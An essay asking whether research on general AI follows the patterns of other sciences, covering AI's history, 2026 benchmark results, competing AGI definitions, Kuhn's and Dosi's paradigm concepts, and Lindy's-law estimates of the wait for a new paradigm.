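# Does research on general AI develop the way other sciences and technologies have?

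## The question and the background it needs

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Researchers have pursued it on and off since the 1950s, and leading AI companies now name it as their goal. People often draw on history when they argue about how soon it will come and how large its effects will be. Some expect AI to mature much as chemistry, steam power and electricity did, while others reply that a technology that thinks has no precedent.

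In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they expect its large economic effects to take decades. A company that installs an AI system today would then be like a factory owner who bought an electric motor in the 1890s. The motor worked, but much of the gain came only after owners rebuilt their factories around it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praises this argument and also presents the rival view, that AI differs from a technology like the car because an AI that writes its own code might build a better AI, which builds a better one in turn. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that this loop,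 known as recursive self-improvement, will arrive by 2028.

Other sciences and technologies have developed in at least six patterns, though both camps tend to speak as if there were only one. AI could fit some of these patterns and not others.

### From the Dartmouth proposal to language models

The field began with general intelligence as its aim. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy and three colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people. They based it on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Their goals included machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they thought they might make a significant advance on at least one of these in one summer.

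Two approaches competed early on. One was the neural network, a system that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes a famous early example, the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 weights, which drove eight outputs. Nobody wrote rules for recognising shapes. Instead, the machine was shown sample images, and its weights strengthened or weakened to fit them better. Today's networks have far more weights, in many layers, but training still means adjusting weights to reduce error on examples.

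The rival approach, symbolic AI, relied on written rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that brains and computers are both machines for processing symbols, and their followers wrote programs that applied logic to explicit statements. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns, and by the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks. Symbolic AI went on to have a boom in expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules. Sales then slumped, grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999.

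During this "AI winter" most researchers worked on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small family of tasks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained of a "retreat into specialized subproblems". Work on some of those subproblems went very well, though. From the 1970s an IBM group under Fred Jelinek worked on speech recognition by estimating which word was likely to follow which. It trained its model on a large body of English text, much of which was a 100-million-word collection of legal documents from IBM's antitrust defence. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammar rules in language processing.

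IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI, and many neural-network researchers worked in engineering or psychology departments. Any claim about how "AI research" has developed therefore depends on which work is counted. The field that went by that name boomed, collapsed and changed direction, while the methods that eventually succeeded had a steadier history under other names, such as pattern recognition and machine learning.

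Neural networks returned to favour slowly. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated back-propagation, a procedure for working out how to adjust each weight in a network with several layers between input and output. Ten years later a commercial machine used such networks to read the digits on bank cheques. The public turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two students entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. It ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of parallel computation, and greatly outperformed programs that specialists had refined for years. Researchers call work with many-layered networks deep learning, and funding shifted to it after 2012.

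Large language models grew out of deep learning. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a passage of text. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that doing this one task well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. They also found that scaling, which means training with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), improved results fairly predictably. This gave them a reason to pay for ever larger models.

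General AI had meanwhile returned as a declared goal. Voss and Jovanović (2023) recount in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose "artificial general intelligence" as a book title in 2002 because they wanted to revive the original aim. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter. But Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term made everyone else's research seem frivolous, although several of those narrow projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

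### What the systems of late 2026 can do

Developers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is useful to examine closely because its designers built it to expose what AI still lacked. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level.

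OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With that software, on a slightly different setting, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The first setup allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the second is closer to how customers would use the product.

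Elsewhere the results are uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"; 吴, 2026) lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. On AutomationBench, which imitates office workflows, Astra scored 41.4%. Reliability is also a problem. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on the disagreement over AGI, reports that Astra can do 12-hour jobs alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute jobs with an 80% success rate. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, accepted reports of a genuine advance but still expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks.

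### One system, several verdicts

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Whether Astra is general AI depends on the definition used.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra meets this definition. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that OpenAI published no score for the model on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks. Astra's 41.4% on office workflows gives little reason to think it meets the definition, but a low score is weak evidence until people have taken the same test.

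ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned the games efficiently, but the games have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the benchmark under the plainer set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego reach the opposite verdict. They count a system as generally intelligent if it has real competence in many domains, at the level we expect of an individual person. Erika Johnson, reporting for the university on their argument, notes that they don't require perfection or a body. By that standard, language models qualified before Astra existed.

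Voss and Jovanović instead require a system to keep learning by itself, in real time, and to retain what it learns. Astra does not meet this requirement. It invents a compact notation for each unfamiliar game, but 虎嗅网 reports that the notation does not accumulate from one task to the next.

Google DeepMind researchers have tried to avoid the yes-or-no question by grading systems on a scale from "No AI" to "Superhuman", with separate scales for narrow and general systems. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the question. She told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, because cognitive abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly. Her objection is stronger against the idea that intelligence is a single quantity than against a definition that lists tasks, so the range of tasks is a more workable standard.

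A forecast of when general AI will arrive means little until the forecaster defines "general AI". Claims about how the research develops are easier to test because they can be checked against existing records.

### Six expectations

Someone who says that AI will develop as other fields did may have any of these in mind:

1. **A community settles on a paradigm.** In the sense of the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, a paradigm is the set of shared model achievements, methods and standards that tells researchers which problems to work on and what counts as solving them.
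2. **Measurement and theory catch up with practice.** Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot analysed, in 1824, how much work an engine can get from heat. Bergen says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful".
3. **Researchers and products specialise.** Fields divide into subfields as knowledge accumulates, and makers fit their products to particular uses.
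4. **A general-purpose technology spreads slowly.** Such a technology finds uses across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Those industries need complementary inventions, including new ways of organising work, before it pays off.
5. **Progress comes mostly in many small steps.** Discontinuities, single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, are rare.
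6. **Each advance takes more research effort than the last.** The easier ideas go first, so a field has to add researchers or equipment just to keep its pace.

The expectations drawn from other sciences and technologies can hold or fail independently. A sudden invention may still spread slowly, so a forecaster of recursive self-improvement could be right about the invention of general AI and a historian of electricity right about its adoption. A change of paradigm need not produce a jump in performance, because a new method often starts out worse than the mature one it replaces. If each advance takes more effort than the last, a field slows only if total effort fails to rise as fast, and AI that does research might supply the extra effort. Specialisation is the expectation that fits general AI least well, since general AI would be one system doing the work of many.

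The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked whether a research programme's revisions predict new facts or only explain away old failures, and that question also applies across the list.

### What past fields can tell us

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. To estimate how long a bridge will take, a builder can add up the time planned for each stage or look at how long similar bridges took. The second method is often more accurate because it includes delays that nobody planned for. It works for bridges because there are many of them and people broadly agree on what counts as similar.

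With AI neither condition holds. Suppose that someone examines five earlier technologies and finds that all five spread slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no opinion about how common slow spread is, gives the next member of the class a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n cases without an exception. For five cases that is 6/7, or 86%. But the rule takes for granted that AI belongs to the class, which is exactly what the two camps dispute. If *q* is the probability that it belongs, and *p* the probability of slow spread if it does not, then

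P(slow spread) = *q* × (n + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − *q*) × *p*.

If *p* is, for illustration, 30% and *q* is 50%, the answer is 58%. Doubling the number of past cases to ten raises the answer only to 61%, whereas increasing *q* to 90% raises it to 80%. A good reason to think AI is, or is not, the same kind of thing as the past cases therefore helps much more than adding cases does.

People place AI in different classes. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) contrasts the steam engine's effect on manual labour with AI's reach into every field that processes information. It also cites researchers who place AI third after the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, but very little follows from a class with only two earlier members. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) suspects that the choice of class is rarely impartial. He argues that people who feel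 uncertain turn to history and choose stories that end well, such as the nuclear arms race that governments managed. This is a fair warning about how people pick their cases, but it doesn't show that AI is new in the respects that matter, which would require looking at causes.

A past pattern is good evidence about AI to the extent that its causes still operate. If electrification was slow because owners had to rebuild factories and retrain staff, its relevance to AI depends on whether AI faces similar obstacles or can do part of the rebuilding itself. The same test applies to research costs, which rose while people did the research and may not follow that pattern if AI does it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts a similar condition on his own view, saying that the comparison with earlier technologies holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive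 self-improvement, makes future effects look very different from past ones.

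## Whether AI has had paradigms in Kuhn's sense

Histories of AI often describe it as a series of paradigm shifts. The phrase goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962), which describes a particular sequence of events, drawn from physics, astronomy and chemistry. If AI has followed that sequence, its next upheaval should come after a period of visible failure, and researchers should find it hard to agree whether the new approach is better. If it hasn't, the idea of paradigms is little help in predicting how general AI will arrive.

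### Kuhn's stages

A young science has rival schools and no paradigm. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was the basic phenomenon and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, while others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. Because they had no shared starting point, each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

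This period ends when one school produces an achievement that wins over most of the next generation. Researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar persuaded most electrical researchers, although he still couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. The profession then ignores anyone who keeps the older views. Franklin wrote that Nollet, once the most influential electrical researcher on the Continent, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

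Kuhn used "paradigm" in several senses and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, tried to clarify the term after Margaret Masterman criticised him for this. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a research community shares, including its theories, instruments and values. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a solved problem that researchers use as a model, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. An exemplar gives researchers new puzzles, ways of approaching them and a standard for judging the answers.

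Solving such puzzles is normal science. Researchers doing it do not test the paradigm, and they ignore or explain away most results that conflict with it. But some of these anomalies are harder to dismiss, and when enough of them accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, often with many competing versions of the same theory. A revolution follows if the community adopts a replacement.

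Chemistry in the 1770s went through all of this. Most chemists believed that a burning body releases a substance called phlogiston. The theory had successes, such as explaining why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. On this theory, each metal was a different earth combined with the same phlogiston. But two problems were growing. In 1756 Joseph Black showed that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) differs from ordinary air, and chemists who had thought that air was the only gas soon had many gases to account for. They had also long known that some metals gain weight when roasted, which is odd if roasting removes phlogiston. At first this looked like an isolated fact, and not everyone took weight to measure the quantity of matter. As chemists used the balance more, they found more cases, and Newton's theory of gravity led them to insist that extra weight meant extra matter. One possible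 defence was that phlogiston had negative weight. By the time Lavoisier began his experiments on gases, Kuhn writes, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists studying gases.

Lavoisier answered that burning bodies take up oxygen from the air. Most chemists decided within a decade that this fitted the facts better, though Joseph Priestley, who had produced the gas, never accepted it. But Lavoisier's followers could no longer explain why metals are so alike, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count such gaps against a theory. Philosophers call the loss of an explanation in this way "Kuhn-loss".

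Chemists had thus changed their minds about what a theory should explain, as well as about combustion. This is one form of incommensurability, the claim that rival paradigms lack shared standards of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from two others: scientists with different paradigms may observe different things in the same scene, or may mean different things by the same word, as Newton and Einstein did by "mass". Kuhn thought that rival paradigms could be compared, but that no neutral procedure could settle the comparison. If both sides had the same list of problems and the same standards, he wrote, they could more or less decide the matter by counting the problems each had solved, but these conditions never hold completely.

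That remark matters for AI, where researchers routinely count solved problems. But this counting doesn't by itself rule out revolutions in AI, because Kuhn gave measurement some weight. Kepler's tables of planetary positions, for example, were far more accurate than any based on Ptolemy's system, and they helped convert astronomers to the view that the Earth moves around the Sun.

### Two Kuhnian histories of AI

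Partridge and Wilks made an early attempt to apply Kuhn's ideas to AI in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*. The paper appeared in *The Foundations of artificial intelligence* (1990), a collection that grew out of a 1986 workshop. They found normal science in the companies producing simple expert systems. They also found a crisis, but it was about how to write programs.

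AI researchers had traditionally written a program, run it, worked out what was wrong and edited it. Partridge and Wilks named this cycle RUDE, for Run-Understand-Debug-Edit. Leading software engineering theorists held that a programmer should first specify the problem completely and then prove that the program solves it, and many AI researchers had begun to feel they should do the same. Partridge and Wilks thought this was a mistake, because some problems have no complete specification. For example, no matter how a linguist describes the set of meaningful English sentences, someone will say something meaningful that falls outside it.

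They noticed that their crisis was odd by Kuhn's standards, because no experiment had contradicted AI and they could not see how one could. They took this as further evidence that AI is engineering and not science. They also ranked six opinions about which programs deserve respect, from "only properly proved programs" down to demonstration programs that merely work, and observed that people holding each opinion looked down on those below it. This sounds more like electrical research before Franklin than a mature science in crisis. Their defence of trial and error still applies, since nobody completely specifies a language model's behaviour in advance, and developers improve models largely by running them and seeing what goes wrong.

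*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) covers a much longer history. Dhar describes an early period of game-playing programs followed by four paradigms, each with its own exemplar. In his account, a new paradigm succeeds because it removes a bottleneck that held back the previous one.

| Paradigm in Dhar's account | Exemplar | Main obstacle it left |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, late 1960s to late 1980s | If-then rules that people write down | Getting knowledge out of experts could take years, and large systems became brittle |
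| Machine learning, from the late 1980s | Relationships that a program learns from examples with known answers | People had to turn raw data into features the program could use |
| Deep learning | Neural networks with many layers, which learn features from raw data | Each system was still built for one application |
| General intelligence | Large networks pre-trained on broad data | Nobody can fully explain or trust the output |

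Diagnosing pneumonia shows the differences. The builders of an expert system would ask doctors for rules. With machine learning, a hospital could collect the records of patients with and without the disease and have a program find what predicts it. Someone would first have to describe each scan using features such as "inflammation", whereas a deep network can take the scan itself as input. A pre-trained model can also draw on what it has learned about other diseases and other places. Dhar calls this last ability "general intelligence", though most definitions of AGI require more.

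The bottlenecks were real, but removing them may not have been revolutionary in Kuhn's sense. In Dhar's summary, each paradigm adds sources of knowledge and capabilities to those of the paradigm before it, whereas a Kuhnian revolution also discards some of what came before. The amount of data preparation people must do falls steadily, from high to minimal, so the whole history could be read as progress on one engineering problem. Dhar also says the deep neural network is the exemplar for both deep learning and general intelligence. If so, pre-training changed how researchers use that exemplar but did not replace it.

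Dhar records one clear loss. The builders of an expert system could point to the rule behind a conclusion, while the knowledge in a neural network is spread across its weights and is very hard to interpret. Chemists had a similar loss when they gave up phlogiston.

### Testing deep learning against Kuhn's account

The switch to deep learning after 2012 is the obvious candidate for a revolution, because it was fast and it changed what most AI researchers do.

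The shift to deep learning did not follow much of a crisis. Expert systems had a crisis in the 1980s, when results fell short of what their builders had promised and funding disappeared. But the methods that gained from that collapse were mostly statistical, and their users were still refining them twenty years later. Designing features by hand was slow and expensive, as Dhar says, but that did not contradict a theory in the way that metals gaining weight when burned contradicted phlogiston theory, which implied they should lose weight.

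Kuhn also observed that scientists often ignore a good idea until a crisis makes them need it, and this part of his account fits AI somewhat better. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke and others suggested that burning bodies absorb something from the air, but few chemists listened. Neural networks were also out of favour for long periods, but they mainly lacked cheap computation and large collections of data, which a crisis would not have supplied.

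The standards of success hardly changed in 2012. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by making fewer errors than its rivals on the same images, in a test they had already accepted. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that benchmarking set the stage for deep learning, so the tests came before the method that won. This is very close to the routine comparison between rival paradigms that Kuhn thought scientists could never quite make.

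The standards for judging AI research did change, but before deep learning. According to *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, data-driven methods generalise from past examples without reference to, or even knowledge about, the thing being modelled. A researcher who wanted to capture how doctors reason would not accept good predictions as a substitute. Dhar says that accurate prediction became the test of knowledge with machine learning, and in language processing statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammars well before 2012. Deep learning then won by standards that the statistical researchers had established.

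The move from symbolic to statistical methods therefore fits Kuhn's account better than the other shift does. It followed a loss of confidence, and the two sides disagreed about what they were trying to achieve. Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, also applies Kuhn's ideas to the rise of data-driven methods, using the contents of AI's longest-running conference series. He emphasises a field's success stories because newcomers learn from them which questions are worth asking. Newcomers learn different lessons from a program that explains its diagnosis than from one that predicts the next word well.

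The evidence on whether the losing methods survived is less clear. Navigation software still finds routes by searching a graph, and many lenders still score applicants with statistical models that are older than deep learning. Continued use is weak evidence against a revolution, though, because Kuhn counted Einstein's work as one even though engineers still use Newton's mechanics. A better test is whether researchers still develop the older methods. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* describes a field that has consolidated around scaling and gives people little reason to explore anything else, which sounds like the aftermath of a revolution. But deep-learning researchers have kept some older methods inside their own systems, whereas the chemists who followed Lavoisier gave up phlogiston entirely. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined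 neural networks with a search through possible moves, and search was the main technique of AI's first decade.

Deep learning can also be treated as the field's first paradigm in Kuhn's sense. AI before 2012 had symbolic, statistical and neural-network schools, some of which did not use the name "AI". Then one striking achievement, AlexNet, attracted most of the next generation of researchers. On this reading, AlexNet resembles Franklin's account of the Leyden jar, and the lack of a preceding crisis is not a problem because a first paradigm has no predecessor to fail. The fit is imperfect, however, because deep learning arrived without a theory, unlike Franklin's paradigm. The reading also understates how much the statistical researchers already agreed on, including their tests.

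### A change of tools or a change of theory

A more basic objection to all these comparisons is that a scientific revolution changes what scientists believe about the world, whereas rules, decision trees and neural networks are ways of getting a computer to do something. An engineer can swap one for another without changing any belief about nature. On this view, replacing hand-made features with a deep network was a change in technology, like replacing propellers with jet engines.

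Some AI researchers would have been happy with that conclusion. Partridge's *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?*, in *The Foundations of artificial intelligence*, summarises Roger Needham's position. Needham compared AI to chemical engineering, found no real difference and concluded that researchers should stop worrying about foundations. Karen Spärck Jones, who asked in what sense an AI program is an experiment, also found that AI programming is best understood as a kind of engineering.

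But some of AI's tools did come with theories. Newell and Simon were making a claim about minds when they held that brains and computers both process symbols. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition wanted a grammar that would determine exactly which strings of words are sentences, and Partridge and Wilks rejected both that aim and the programs built on it. Dhar notes that psychologists, neuroscientists and linguists have more recently taken up deep neural networks to explain intelligence. For them, choosing between rules and networks is partly a choice between theories, which it isn't for a company that wants a better image classifier. The objection therefore applies to most of what AI laboratories do, but not to the part of AI that overlaps with the study of the mind.

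The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea to cases like the company's. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) argued that technical change in an industry tends to keep going in one direction because firms share a technological paradigm, which consists of a model of the technology and the particular problems that model poses. The encyclopedia entry *technological paradigm* gives the microprocessor as an example. Once firms had adopted it, the problems were to increase its computing capacity and reduce its size. Progress on such problems follows what Dosi called a technological trajectory. Neither scientific discovery nor customer demand alone determines the paradigm. The STEPS Centre's summary of the paper stresses that technical progress results from technical and economic factors acting together.

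This describes deep learning well. The model is a many-layered network whose weights a training procedure adjusts. The main problem is how to train larger networks on more data at a bearable cost, and scaling is the trajectory. Economic forces helped select it, since graphics processors developed for video games made large networks affordable. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* identifies two processes that may be reducing the variety of AI research: economies of scale and scope, and collective choice problems, in which each researcher may do best by joining the popular approach even if the field would gain from more variety.

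Dosi's notion fits AI better than Kuhn's does. It requires no crisis, and it allows old and new methods to compete on the same measures and to stay in use together. It also gives money a central place, whereas Kuhn said in his preface that he had left technology and economic conditions almost entirely out of his account. Its weakness is that it is easy to satisfy. Many successful technologies have a standard design and an obvious direction of improvement, so calling deep learning a technological paradigm is a weak claim. Kuhn's stricter notion remains useful for the older dispute over whether AI should explain thinking or only reproduce its results.

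Kuhn's and Dosi's accounts differ on when deep learning could be replaced. On Kuhn's account, deep learning would probably have to run into serious problems first, while on Dosi's, a rival could displace it while it was still improving, by doing the same work better or more cheaply.

### "New paradigm" as laboratories use it

People who build AI systems have long used the word "paradigm" much more freely than Kuhn or Dosi did. In 1983 Balzer, Cheatham and Green announced a "new paradigm" for software, in which programmers would revise a formal specification and then turn it into a program more or less automatically. Partridge and Wilks replied that this approach still assumed a formal specification, an assumption they wanted AI to give up.

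AI laboratories today may call a new way of training the same kind of model a new paradigm. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told WIRED that the company considered it a new paradigm. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to train a language model to reason at length before answering. The change was important because developers could now improve results by using more computation for each answer as well as for training. But o1 was still a pre-trained neural network, and OpenAI still compared it with earlier models on shared benchmarks. In Kuhn's terms this is productive normal science, and in Dosi's it is continued progress along the same trajectory.

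When someone predicts that general AI will need a new paradigm, they could mean a new training method, a replacement for neural networks or a new theory of intelligence. These may take very different amounts of time to develop. OpenAI released o1 less than two years after ChatGPT, while neural networks took more than fifty years after Rosenblatt's Perceptron to dominate the field.

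## How long general AI would have to wait for another paradigm

People who doubt that general AI is close often argue like this:

1. Large language models cannot become general AI, however far developers scale them.
2. General AI therefore needs a new paradigm.
3. New paradigms are rare.
4. So general AI is a long way off.

"Paradigm" here means a major new approach to building AI, a looser sense than Kuhn's. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion.

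### Whether scaling is enough

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, cites LeCun's view that current systems lack causal reasoning and world models. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with other methods, especially the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Alexander describes LeCun as open to general AI that uses deep learning but not language models, which would require less change than Marcus's approach.

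The review separates the question of whether more computation will keep improving the models from the question of whether those improvements will ever result in general intelligence, which people often confuse. The first premise is true if the answer to either question is no.

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

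The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may well come from far fewer than 475 people.

AAAI asked about "current AI approaches", which covers more than language models, so in that respect the answer goes further than the first premise. But a researcher who expected general AI to come from a language model with one modest addition, such as better memory, could also have answered "unlikely". AAAI also asked whether scaling would work, not how long an alternative would take.

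The survey is also old for this field. The Decoder lists weaknesses the panel saw in the systems of the time, including poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. GPT-6 Astra now completes 12-hour jobs about half the time, so planning has improved a great deal, but what the model learns in one task still doesn't carry over to the next.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, was 2028. Respondents could give these dates without having a view on whether scaling is enough.

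### Additions and replacements

General AI may not need a new paradigm, even if scaling alone is not enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how developers now build AI. They pre-train a large transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on human-generated data, then train it further and freeze its weights. In use, the model can reason at length, look things up and operate other software. According to the report, there is a "relatively broad consensus" that this approach is not enough for human-level AGI.

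However, they class much of what is missing as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or ways of optimising a network. The evolutions include much longer working memory, continual learning and reliable decisions in interactive settings. Large groups of researchers are already trying to add all of these to the biggest models.

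The distinction between a paradigm shift and an evolution is blurry for world models, which matter most to LeCun. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models among the possible paradigm shifts, but they also discuss robust internal world models as an evolution. LeCun could therefore be right about what is missing even if ordinary work on existing models supplies it.

The report is mainly about what follows human-level AI. It treats paradigm shifts as one of four routes to superintelligence, which it describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are further scaling, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. A paradigm shift might make systems need much less data or energy, perhaps by using hardware modelled on the brain's neurons. It might also help with a problem the report calls the abstraction barrier: current models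 learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be bad at forming new ones from raw data. Fixing this may require learning by interaction.

Genewein and colleagues think that paradigm shifts are likely to come when developers can get no further by evolving the current paradigm, and that predicting them is "near impossible". This is a problem for sceptics as well as optimists, because a shift that nobody can predict could still come soon.

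### Lindy's law

Alexander tries to quantify this ignorance. His list of landmark advances includes neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length (2024). He treats these as branches of a family tree and asks how far back general AI and language models would have a common ancestor. If LeCun is right, the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer.

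To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In an earlier essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander explains the rule with geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds a sign saying that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived just before the end of a very long gap. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

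The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose that the last comparable advance came *a* years ago and that today is a random moment in the gap between it and the next one. The fraction *f* of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole gap lasts *a*/*f* years, so the remaining wait is longer than *t* years if *a*/*f* is greater than *a* + *t*, which happens when *f* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Therefore

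P(wait > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

This probability is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait equals the age of the last advance. It is three-quarters when *t* = *a*/3, so there is a 25% chance that the wait will be shorter than a third of that age. For an advance as big as the transformer, now nine years old, the median is nine years and the 25% point is three. For one as big as deep learning, the median is sixteen years and the 25% point is a little over five. Alexander points out that people who think language models are enough also expect to wait about three to five years.

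The formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 3*a*, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning. A long wait is therefore quite possible on Alexander's calculation, but the calculation weakens the case for being confident of one.

### How far to trust the numbers

The result depends heavily on which past advance is comparable to the one that general AI needs.

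| Last advance of comparable size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Statistical methods replacing written grammars (about 1992) | 34 | 11 years | 34 years | 23% |
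| Neural networks (late 1950s) | about 68 | 23 years | 68 years | 13% |

The fourth row is not on Alexander's list, but the move from symbolic to statistical methods fits Kuhn's account better than the later changes do. Someone who thinks general AI must break with deep learning could reasonably use one of the last two rows, and then the wait does look long. Alexander replies that general AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The brain is good evidence that some network of neurons can be generally intelligent, but much weaker evidence that a network trained by today's methods can be.

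The dates are debatable as well. Alexander dates the transformer from its invention but deep learning from roughly when it began to beat its rivals. Counting from the 1986 demonstration of back-propagation would make deep learning 40 years old and move its 25% point from five years to thirteen. The next paradigm may also have already arrived, in an advance from the past year or two whose importance nobody has noticed yet.

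Lindy's law uses only the time since the last advance. A forecast can instead use the average gap between advances, by assuming that big advances arrive at random, at a steady average rate. The time since the last advance then doesn't affect the forecast, and the chance of waiting more than *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average gap. Alexander's six advances span about 66 years, so *m* is about 13. That gives a 25% chance of another within four years and an even chance within nine, very close to the Lindy figures for the transformer. The agreement is partly luck, since this method counts all six advances as equally important. The two methods differ more on long waits. The chance of waiting over 30 years is 23% under Lindy's law and 10% at a steady rate.

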